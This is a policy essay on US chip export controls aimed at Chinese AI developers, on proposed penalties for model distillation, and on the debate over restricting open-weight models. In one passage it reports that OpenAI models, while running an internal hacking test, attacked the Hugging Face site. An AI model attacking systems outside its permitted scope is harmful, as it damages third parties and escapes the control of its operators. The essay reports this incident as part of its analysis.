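Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. A BIS rule of October 2023 restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters but did not expressly mention renting. In May 2025, BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could require a licence or lead to penalties if the work might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training remained largely unrestricted. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips in the world, and data centres there rented computing power to China.

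BIS closed most of this route with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The rule treats companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo in the same way, and it covers their foreign subsidiaries. In H100s, the threshold works out as follows:

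12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

With newer hardware, it takes only 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The count appears to combine all of a data centre's Chinese customers, and it includes any other data centres that share the work as a single system.

The threshold is low for a developer of large models. On the assumptions used earlier for K3, pretraining would take about two weeks on 20,000 Hopper chips, but about a year in a data centre just under the limit, with 757 H100s. A lab could still use that many chips to fine-tune a model, train a small one or serve a modest number of customers. It could also rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would hardly help with one big training run, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it would work for answering customers' questions.

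The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre starts to use its existing chips for a large Chinese customer, BIS counts the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and promised to consider each request on its merits, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

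Much of the enforcement falls on companies that sell servers. They have to find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers indirect arrangements, such as a data centre whose customer is a non-Chinese company training models for a Chinese one. A seller may struggle to discover this, since the training contract is between the data centre's customer and the Chinese company.

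BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now says the phrase "for an entity" always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company that was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. Many companies had read the phrase more narrowly, and BIS has invited them to report themselves.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. American companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. Commerce has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The United States needs these countries' cooperation because it can't easily inspect a data centre in Johor, Malaysia,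 by itself.

The rule has some large gaps. It covers only data centres abroad, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products and videos, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. More importantly for published weights, the rule depends on who receives the computing power, so running a Chinese model isn't enough to trigger it. A Thai company that runs K3 for Thai customers isn't supplying computing power to Moonshot, so it can carry on.

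Doubts about BIS's authority could lead a court to strike down part of the rule, though BIS's power over the chips themselves is much better established. The government may also be divided over the rule. BIS announced that it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of internal disagreement.

### What the rule could cost Moonshot

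The best evidence that this approach might work comes from Moonshot, which has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. In late November, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Business Times article that carried the report. The source said computing capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall.

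This estimate comes from one anonymous person's account of an internal forecast, and Moonshot won't lose everything if BIS grants some of its suppliers licences. Moonshot has also stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Europe may not help much, because the rule applies to foreign data centres everywhere. The estimate is still plausible, because a 20,000-chip cluster like the one reportedly behind K3 is more than 26 times the threshold. If a report in The Information is right, Moonshot has also already changed its behaviour by scrapping a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

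Other Chinese developers may suffer less. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. The rule will therefore hurt some companies badly and others only a little, depending more on how they obtain computing power than on how dangerous their models are.

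### Zhipu and the Entity List

BIS put the Beijing developer Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, the same week it published the Diffusion Rule. BIS said it did so because Zhipu's AI research was advancing China's military modernisation. Anyone supplying Zhipu with an item subject to the EAR, such as a server or engineering software, now needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

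The list restricts only what goes to the company. An American can't send Zhipu a controlled chip, but the listing doesn't stop her from buying Zhipu's services or downloading its models. It doesn't stop Zhipu from downloading open-weight American models either, since the EAR exclude published software and technology. The listing also doesn't freeze Zhipu's bank accounts. A year after BIS listed it, the company sold shares to the public in Hong Kong.

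Zhipu has kept releasing model weights, with GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026. US government testers thought GLM-5.2 important enough to assess. This is good evidence that a listing doesn't stop a company from training strong models or giving them away, at least for the first two years.

Zhipu's releases since the listing are much weaker evidence that the listing had no effect, because nobody knows what the company would have released without it. The listing may have delayed Zhipu by six months or made each model more expensive, and the company would still have published an impressive series. The listing may also have changed less than it appears. As a Chinese company, Zhipu already needed a licence for the most advanced chips, and until November 2026 it could rent them abroad, so the listing mainly extended the restrictions to other equipment and software.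 In that case, a failure to stop Zhipu would be little guide to what happens when a government actually cuts off a developer's computing.

Moonshot is the obvious company to compare with Zhipu. It was not on the list in spring 2026, and it released models of broadly similar quality at about the same rate. If the listing had crippled Zhipu, one would expect a gap between them. But two companies are a very small sample, and these two differ in money, staff, research methods and suppliers. A serious comparison would need figures for how much computing power each company had before and after January 2025, what it paid, and which projects it abandoned.

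The listing may also have helped Zhipu by pushing it to adapt to Chinese hardware early. Zhipu has worked with Huawei to build systems on Huawei's Ascend processors, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that developers who have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start under the new rule. However, DeepSeek has also worked with Huawei, and it wasn't on the list when it began, so the listing can't be the whole explanation.

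The November rule may provide a better test than the listing did. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The same source partly blamed American developers' improved defences against distillation, so even this delay has at least two causes. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

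### Penalties for distillation

Distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less computing power, so it offers a way around a shortage of chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, calls this a loophole in the chip controls. Several officials and members of Congress already want penalties for distillation, though whether anyone can prove that a particular company did it is a separate problem.

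The main proposal is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced in April 2026, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The person asking the questions must also have done at least one of three things:

- got round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
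- used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- broken terms of service that forbid using the answers to train other models.

Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as many accounts acting together or a burst of queries that coincides with work on another model.

The definition is broad. It requires a breach of the terms of service, but no fraud or minimum number of queries. The bill's list of "entities of concern" includes companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries, as well as any foreign person who carries out such an attack. Read literally, the bill could cover a Canadian student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers in breach of a provider's terms. Training that the provider permits would be exempt. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing law is probably too weak to stop coordinated, state-linked extraction, but wants the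 bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to determine who had carried out such attacks. According to *Just Security*'s *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government would then publish a list of attackers, and a committee of officials would vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List. The President could also impose blocking sanctions but wouldn't have to. *Just Security* defends this discretion because it leaves room to bargain, since a company that stopped its attacks could hope to avoid the sanctions.

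An Entity List entry would be a slightly odd punishment for distillation. It would restrict the offender's access to chips and software, but it might not restrict its access to a model's outputs, because BIS's published opinions do not treat remote use of hosted software as an export. The American provider would still have to cut the offender off under its own terms of service, which it could already do without the listing. Blocking sanctions would prohibit the provider from serving the company at all.

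The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, enacted in January 2023, already targets stolen technology. It requires the President to report foreign persons who have knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. For each company he reports, he must impose at least five penalties from a list of 12 that includes blocking sanctions and export restrictions, unless he waives them in the national interest.

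It is hard to show that distillation is theft of a trade secret. A provider keeps its weights secret, but it sells answers to the public, and American trade-secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering alone as improper. The government's case would be stronger if the company doing the distilling had used false identities or broken contracts, but the government would still have to identify the secret that was taken. A pattern spread across millions of answers is a much less familiar kind of secret than a stolen design. H.R. 8283 would avoid this argument by making the extraction itself an offence.

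Officials have threatened penalties several times. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House promised to explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for large covert campaigns that amount to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*).

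No listing for distillation appears to have followed by early December 2026. BIS had listed Zhipu earlier, for another reason. VOA's 3 December report on the pressure on Zhipu and Moonshot describes the new chip rule and the American developers' own defences, but no new sanctions.

The threat of a listing may still deter companies that depend on foreign customers. But in September, two months after Bessent's warning, Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Some of those exchanges may have come before the warning, so they don't prove that it failed. The private defences seem to have had more effect so far. A source told The Business Times that they had slowed Moonshot down, and that the company had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

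### What blocking sanctions could reach

Blocking sanctions are far harsher than the Entity List. The Treasury freezes any of the target's property that is in the United States or held by an American, and Americans need permission to pay the target, work for it or sell it anything. The same rules automatically apply to companies in which blocked parties own half or more. Foreign banks usually avoid the target too, because they need access to dollars.

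For a company like Zhipu, this would mean losing American customers for its hosted service and probably many others. An American website might have to close Zhipu's official account. *Just Security* supports sanctions if milder measures fail. It warns that they would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and recommends transition periods and general licences to limit the disruption.

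Two legal limits make it doubtful that sanctions on a developer would also cover its published weights.

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict foreign dealings during a declared emergency. In 1988 Congress added an exemption, known as the Berman Amendment after Representative Howard Berman, and widened it in 1994. It bars the President from regulating imports or exports of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. The exemption applies whatever the format, and the statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

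There is a reasonable argument that published weights qualify for the exemption, since anyone may download and study them and the statute's list of examples is open-ended. The opposing argument is that people use weights to do work, much as they use a machine, and hardly anyone reads them. Treasury regulations give this some support, because several sanctions programmes deny the exemption to exports of software subject to the EAR. But published weights are not subject to the EAR, and an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it, so the government would need a new argument for that case. No court appears to have decided whether weights qualify.

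The exemption would probably protect a download better than a hosted service. The Treasury interprets it as covering only material that is complete when the transaction takes place. A GLM-5.2 file is complete before anyone downloads it, but Zhipu's server generates an answer only after the customer asks a question. Paid support or custom training would be even harder to fit under the exemption. Sanctions could therefore take away much of a developer's income while leaving its free product largely unaffected.

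The other limit comes from a case about Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it for laundering, and six of its users sued. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled for the users in November 2024, reasoning that IEEPA lets the President block property and that property has to be something a person can own. The developers had given up the ability to change or delete some of the programs. Nobody could stop anyone else from using those programs, so the court concluded that nobody owned them and the Treasury couldn't block them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

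Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash programs in that the developer can't alter or withdraw a copy on someone else's disk. But the analogy is imperfect, because those programs run on a shared network that no single person controls, while each copy of a model's weights sits on a machine whose owner can delete it. Developers also usually release weights under a licence, which suggests that they still own something, perhaps a copyright. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since an automatic process sets most of the numbers. The ruling also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

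Neither limit protects the company itself. *Van Loon* concerned programs with no owner, and the Berman Amendment concerns information. Zhipu has bank accounts, customers and contracts, and the Treasury can block all of those. The limits also don't restrict BIS's chip controls, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act. Congress could write a new law that covered weights explicitly, though that law would face a First Amendment challenge. As Just Security describes it, H.R. 8283 relies on IEEPA instead, so both limits probably apply to it.

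### Smuggling, efficient training and lost sales

Smuggling is the most familiar objection to chip controls. Mint reported in mid-2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April of that year. If each chip cost $50,000 including its share of a server, which is a guess at black-market prices, that would be 20,000 chips, as many as in the cluster reportedly used for K3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

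This is a serious leak, but it does far less damage than a leak of weights would. A smuggler has to move each chip separately, and every shipment costs money and risks seizure. A developer also needs thousands of chips in one place, with reliable power and networking, to train a large model. Moonshot's reported trouble with the new rule also suggests that smuggled chips can't easily replace what it rents abroad.

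More efficient training is a harder problem for chip controls. Chinese developers with few chips have had a strong reason to get more from each one, and other developers can copy the methods they publish. Zhipu says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters at about a third of the size or less. The November threshold is fixed in TPP, so it restricts training less as methods become more efficient. If K3's pretraining would take a year on 757 H100s, a method that halved the computing would cut that to six months, and another halving would cut it to three. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to maintain its effect.

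How much efficiency gains matter depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep American developers ahead, the gains do less harm, since those developers can use the same methods on far more chips. If the aim is to keep a particular ability out of China, such as finding security holes automatically, efficiency gains eventually defeat it, and the controls only give defenders more time. Supporters often move between these two aims, but evidence that controls serve one isn't always evidence that they serve the other.

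Chip makers object that they lose sales to Chinese rivals. Eastland reported in *Business Standard* in early December 2026 that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less-advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, although the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia has also stopped selling licensed H200s there. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. Under the November rule, chip makers could also lose customers elsewhere in Asia. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries covered by the new licence requirement.

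Nvidia may lose less directly than these figures suggest, because when advanced chips are scarce it can sell to American customers what it can't sell to Chinese ones. ASML has fewer alternative buyers. The larger worry is that Chinese developers will now buy Huawei's processors, which will help Huawei pay for better ones. Triolo told VOA that China still struggles to provide enough computing for training, and called 2027 a critical year for showing whether its own systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks Chinese developers could become less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time. If he is right, chip controls will become less effective each year.

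### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress has tried to put several of these controls into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that has passed every year for more than half a century. Kasanmascheff (2026) reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, as of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, while the House version contained no comparable restrictions. According to Eastland, leaders of both chambers have since agreed to attach three bills to the final package. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed.

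The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. It would not ban sales of the older H200 outright, and may leave the case-by-case policy for them in place. The version introduced in the House would also have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and let it block them by joint resolution. The version for the defence bill includes provisions against Chinese AI companies using advanced chips remotely. Depending on the wording, these could give BIS the clear authority that WilmerHale finds missing from the November rule.

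To address smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad have location tracking or some other means of monitoring. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Days before the agreement, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. That weakens the argument that tracking isn't feasible, though smugglers will have every reason to try to disable the tracking.

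The Match Act covers chipmaking machines from ASML, Tokyo Electron and other companies. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier draft would have banned the companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission. Over several years, controls on these machines could matter more than the limits on Nvidia, because Huawei can't supply the chips that Chinese developers lack unless its manufacturers have the equipment to make them.

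H.R. 8283 is not among the three, although Just Security had thought it might join the defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Unless Congress adds it to the defence bill or passes it separately before the session ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The three chip bills have a good chance of passing, but in the first days of December negotiators had not yet released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

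## The case for leaving published weights free

People who want governments to leave published weights alone usually start from the point that a ban would hurt lawful users a lot and barely affect the people it was meant to stop. If the US government forbade Americans to use Kimi K3, hospitals, universities and start-ups would delete it, while criminals would keep their copies and people abroad would go on downloading it.

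Some defenders of open weights object only to bans on models that are already public. Others also want developers to stay free to publish new models, while governments deal with the dangers by protecting likely targets and punishing misuse. Arguments against banning public models don't automatically support this broader position, because a government can still block the release of an unpublished model.

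### The letters of July 2026

After Moonshot released K3, reports spread that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models, and two groups of companies wrote letters opposing a ban.

Nearly 200 companies, writing through a new group called the Little Tech Association, urged President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios not to ban Chinese open-weight models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton among them. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, they asked for excellent American open models, continued access to "open models already available worldwide", and targeted safeguards instead of broad prohibitions. The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*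 reports a warning from one member, Suhail Doshi, that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business and force others to pay more to providers such as Anthropic. Immediate collapse seems unlikely for companies that could switch to an American open model, but higher costs are easy to believe.

Larger companies published their own letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and the letter never directly mentioned China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reports that more than 50 companies had backed the letter by 28 July. By 3 August, more than 270 had. OpenAI and Google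 joined within days, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The signatories asked the US government to end talk of "premature restrictions". They also asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and a clear legal line between ordinary distillation and unlawful extraction from closed models. They conceded that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

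Commercial interests help explain who signed the letter. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic earns its revenue from access to closed models, as Axios reports in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). But OpenAI and Google signed even though they also sell closed models. Signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

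### Research, competition and countries without their own models

Published weights let researchers keep a fixed copy of a model and measure what happens inside it. With a hosted model they see mostly answers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the experiment. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that scientists generally shouldn't choose a closed model over an open-weight one just because the closed one scores better. It acknowledges that open-weight models can require a lot of computing power and expertise, though shared research facilities now offer free access to the internal states of some widely used ones.

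The letter's signatories go further and compare open weights to open-source software, where outsiders find and repair flaws. The comparison is only partly right. A programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so outsiders have to look for flaws by experiment. Many users also get software fixes through automatic updates, whereas a developer can't push a repair to every downloaded model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), certain major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing, which is part of the outside scrutiny that is supposed to make openness safe.

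The competition argument is simpler. A company that builds on a hosted model depends on its provider's prices and decisions. If it builds on published weights, it can move to another cloud company, keep its data on its own machines and use a small model for work that doesn't need a large one. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts most of this.

Many governments struggle to get any capable model that they control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) collects figures on how unevenly computing power is spread across the world. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent computing, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and China has about 15 percent. A country without the chips or money to train a model can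 still download a small one, adapt it to local languages and run it on ordinary servers. The June shutdown of Fable 5 showed foreign users that they risk losing access when they rely on a hosted model.

Open weights give such a country only limited independence, though. It can keep using the model it has, but it relies on a foreign developer to publish the next one. Gomes similarly concedes that cheap access to other people's models doesn't enable a country to train its own.

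### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The favourite example of the letter's supporters is a cyberattack in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The models were being run on an internal test of hacking ability, according to the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but the model's safeguards did not identify the work as defensive. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company then used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly" (interview in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*).

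The case supports two of the letter's claims, that closed models can cause harm and that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them. It is less clear that the defender's model had to be public. A trusted-access scheme, like the one Anthropic used to give selected partners Mythos 5, might have worked just as well for Hugging Face if the company had already been enrolled. The case is also a single incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

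Giving attackers and defenders the same model may favor attackers. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, calls this "the bad scenario", because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their systems. He wants defenders to have a better model and to get it first. Open publication can't provide this head start, although a period of restricted access before publication could.

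The balance between attack and defence probably varies by field. A software company can write a patch in hours and send it to millions of machines, even if many owners are slow to install it. Defenders may fare much worse in biology. In his reply to the letter on Anthropic's website, Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and wants tests to settle it.

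### Protecting targets and punishing misuse

Governments can leave published weights unrestricted and still act against misuse. They can require hospitals to fix known security holes and laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, and they can prosecute people who use a model for fraud. These measures also work against attackers who use a closed model or no model at all.

Another option is to hold companies liable. Gomes points to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A company that sells a product built on a model, or substantially modifies one, can be liable as its manufacturer even if it was not at fault. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a modified model for free would probably not be liable.

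Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on use can be as onerous as rules on models, often more so, and cites the EU's AI Act. Under rules on use, a developer doesn't have to apply for a licence, but a hospital or a bank may have to do compliance work instead, and there are far more hospitals than model developers.

Punishment also comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for fraud, where courts can order compensation and a prison sentence may deter others. But punishment does little against someone who is willing to die in an attack, or whom the police can't identify.

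### The open-weight paradox

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can make AI less safe by leaving governments less informed about who uses it and for what. He expects that people who lose lawful access to good models and have no supervised alternative will use AI through unapproved channels, depend more heavily on foreign clouds, and move to providers outside Western regulation.

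Gomes offers several kinds of evidence, all indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which US prosecutors broke up. The case shows that people evade bans on things they badly want, but also that governments sometimes catch them, and chips, unlike weights, are physical goods. Gomes also cites the rapid growth in public models on Hugging Face, some of which people can run in compressed form on home computers. That growth happened while publication was lawful, so restriction can't have caused it.

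The third item is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in spring 2025, in which 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. This comes closest to the behaviour Gomes predicts, but it concerns workplace rules, and a leader could answer yes because of a single employee. The survey also doesn't show whether the bans raised or lowered total use. If a thousand employees stop using a tool and fifty continue secretly, those fifty are harder to supervise, but the total risk may still fall. A proper test would compare use before and after a government banned a set of weights, and Gomes's account doesn't include one.

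His comparison with encryption is better. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software and largely failed because the code was easy to copy. Weights are also files that can be copied, although running the largest models takes far more hardware than encrypting an email.

The paper gives only limited support to people who want no controls. Gomes accepts that licences and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that these gains may disappear without supervised alternatives. He would build the supervision into chips. One of his proposed rules would tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them freely, which means they would hardly be open-weight in the ordinary sense.

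### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a restriction on publishing weights may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are particularly hostile to prior restraints, rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. The argument that weights deserve this protection goes back to two disputes over encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. The government treated encryption as a controlled export, and the State Department refused him permission to share either his paper or his source code, the human-readable text of the program. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that the paper and the source code were both speech. It extended that reasoning to machine-readable object code.

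In 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code was still protected even though it could be turned into a working program. The judges expressly declined to decide whether object code was protected. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before that panel ruled. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but is not binding precedent.

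*Junger v. Daley*, decided by another appeals court in 2000, does bind courts in four states. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming, but it sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, an appeals court in New York agreed that source code could be speech but still let a judge forbid distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did and affected expression only incidentally.

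Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that these cases don't extend to weights. A programmer can understand the author's method by reading source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at billions of weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. Rozenshtein also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that a padlock isn't speech, even though taking one apart teaches you a great deal about padlocks. If an object counted as speech because people could learn about it by examining it, the First Amendment would cover everything.

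Being unreadable doesn't by itself put a model's weights outside the First Amendment, because nobody reads the raw numbers in a music file either, and the song is plainly protected. But a music file reproduces something a person composed. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), by several legal scholars, argues that no person writes a model's weights, and that developers design a general model to produce answers that neither they nor its users had in mind. It concludes that weights will almost never be anyone's expression, and that a safety rule can restrict them for what they do.

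Another contributor to Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues instead that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves because they are models of expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly drawn. The 2024 group expects a more lenient test, which requires a rule to serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than it needs to.

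Rozenshtein has the better reading of the cases, but he allows some speech claims. A ban on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, much as a ban on video games would violate players' rights even though nobody reads a game's object code. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use hosted models. It would matter more to someone whose country or employer had no acceptable host. The government also couldn't ban a model for criticising the President, whether or not its weights count as speech.

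### A licence that would survive in court

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. He argues that export control is the only realistic tool the government has now, and that it would let the government restrict models with few checks. Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* quotes him on why he finds both possible outcomes of a court challenge unattractive. If the government restricted weights and lost, it could lose its power over their release in the near term, and Congress might give up on writing a better law. If the government won, officials would keep a power with few limits.

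American law has a model for such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. The judges in *Bernstein* faulted the encryption rules for lacking such safeguards. Under a similar rule for weights, an agency might have 30 days to test a model and would then have to persuade a judge that publication was too dangerous. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could publish. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, gave no reasons and took effect before any judge had considered it.

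The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* also recommends involving a judge and setting a clear threshold for government action. It cites Anthropic's draft bill, which defines a catastrophic risk as a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Even with those numbers, an official would have to predict before release whether a model could contribute to such an event. Court review also takes time, which is tolerable before a model is published but a serious problem once it is spreading.

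### Testing before release

In his reply to the letter, Amodei accepts much of the case against bans but rejects the conclusion that developers should be free to publish whatever they like. He writes that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. But he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

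The timing of a test matters more for open weights, because the developer can't withdraw them if testers find a serious problem after release. Testers would also have to examine the model without its safeguards, since users can remove them. Even then, testers might miss abilities that somebody later brings out with new data or better tools. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged the techniques for reducing risks from open-weight models immature, though it called filtering harmful topics out of the training data promising.

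A test requirement amounts to a ban on publication for any model that fails. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have worked roughly this way. It would have required developers to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, or else take precautions that were probably impossible with an open release. The 2024 *Lawfare* group thought this constitutional even if a developer had to shelve a model until safety methods improved significantly. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which also stops protesters from burning effigies.

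A test requirement is harder to enforce against foreign developers. If Moonshot refused an American test and published anyway, the government could ignore the refusal or forbid Americans to use the model, which is the ban that Amodei calls useless. He recognises that testing has to be global to work, and he hopes China would join in, at least against biological weapons, because it has as much to fear from them. Without China's cooperation, the requirement would stop dangerous releases by American developers but not by Chinese ones, and the Americans would complain, with some justification, that they had lost the market for nothing.

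### Facts and values in the dispute

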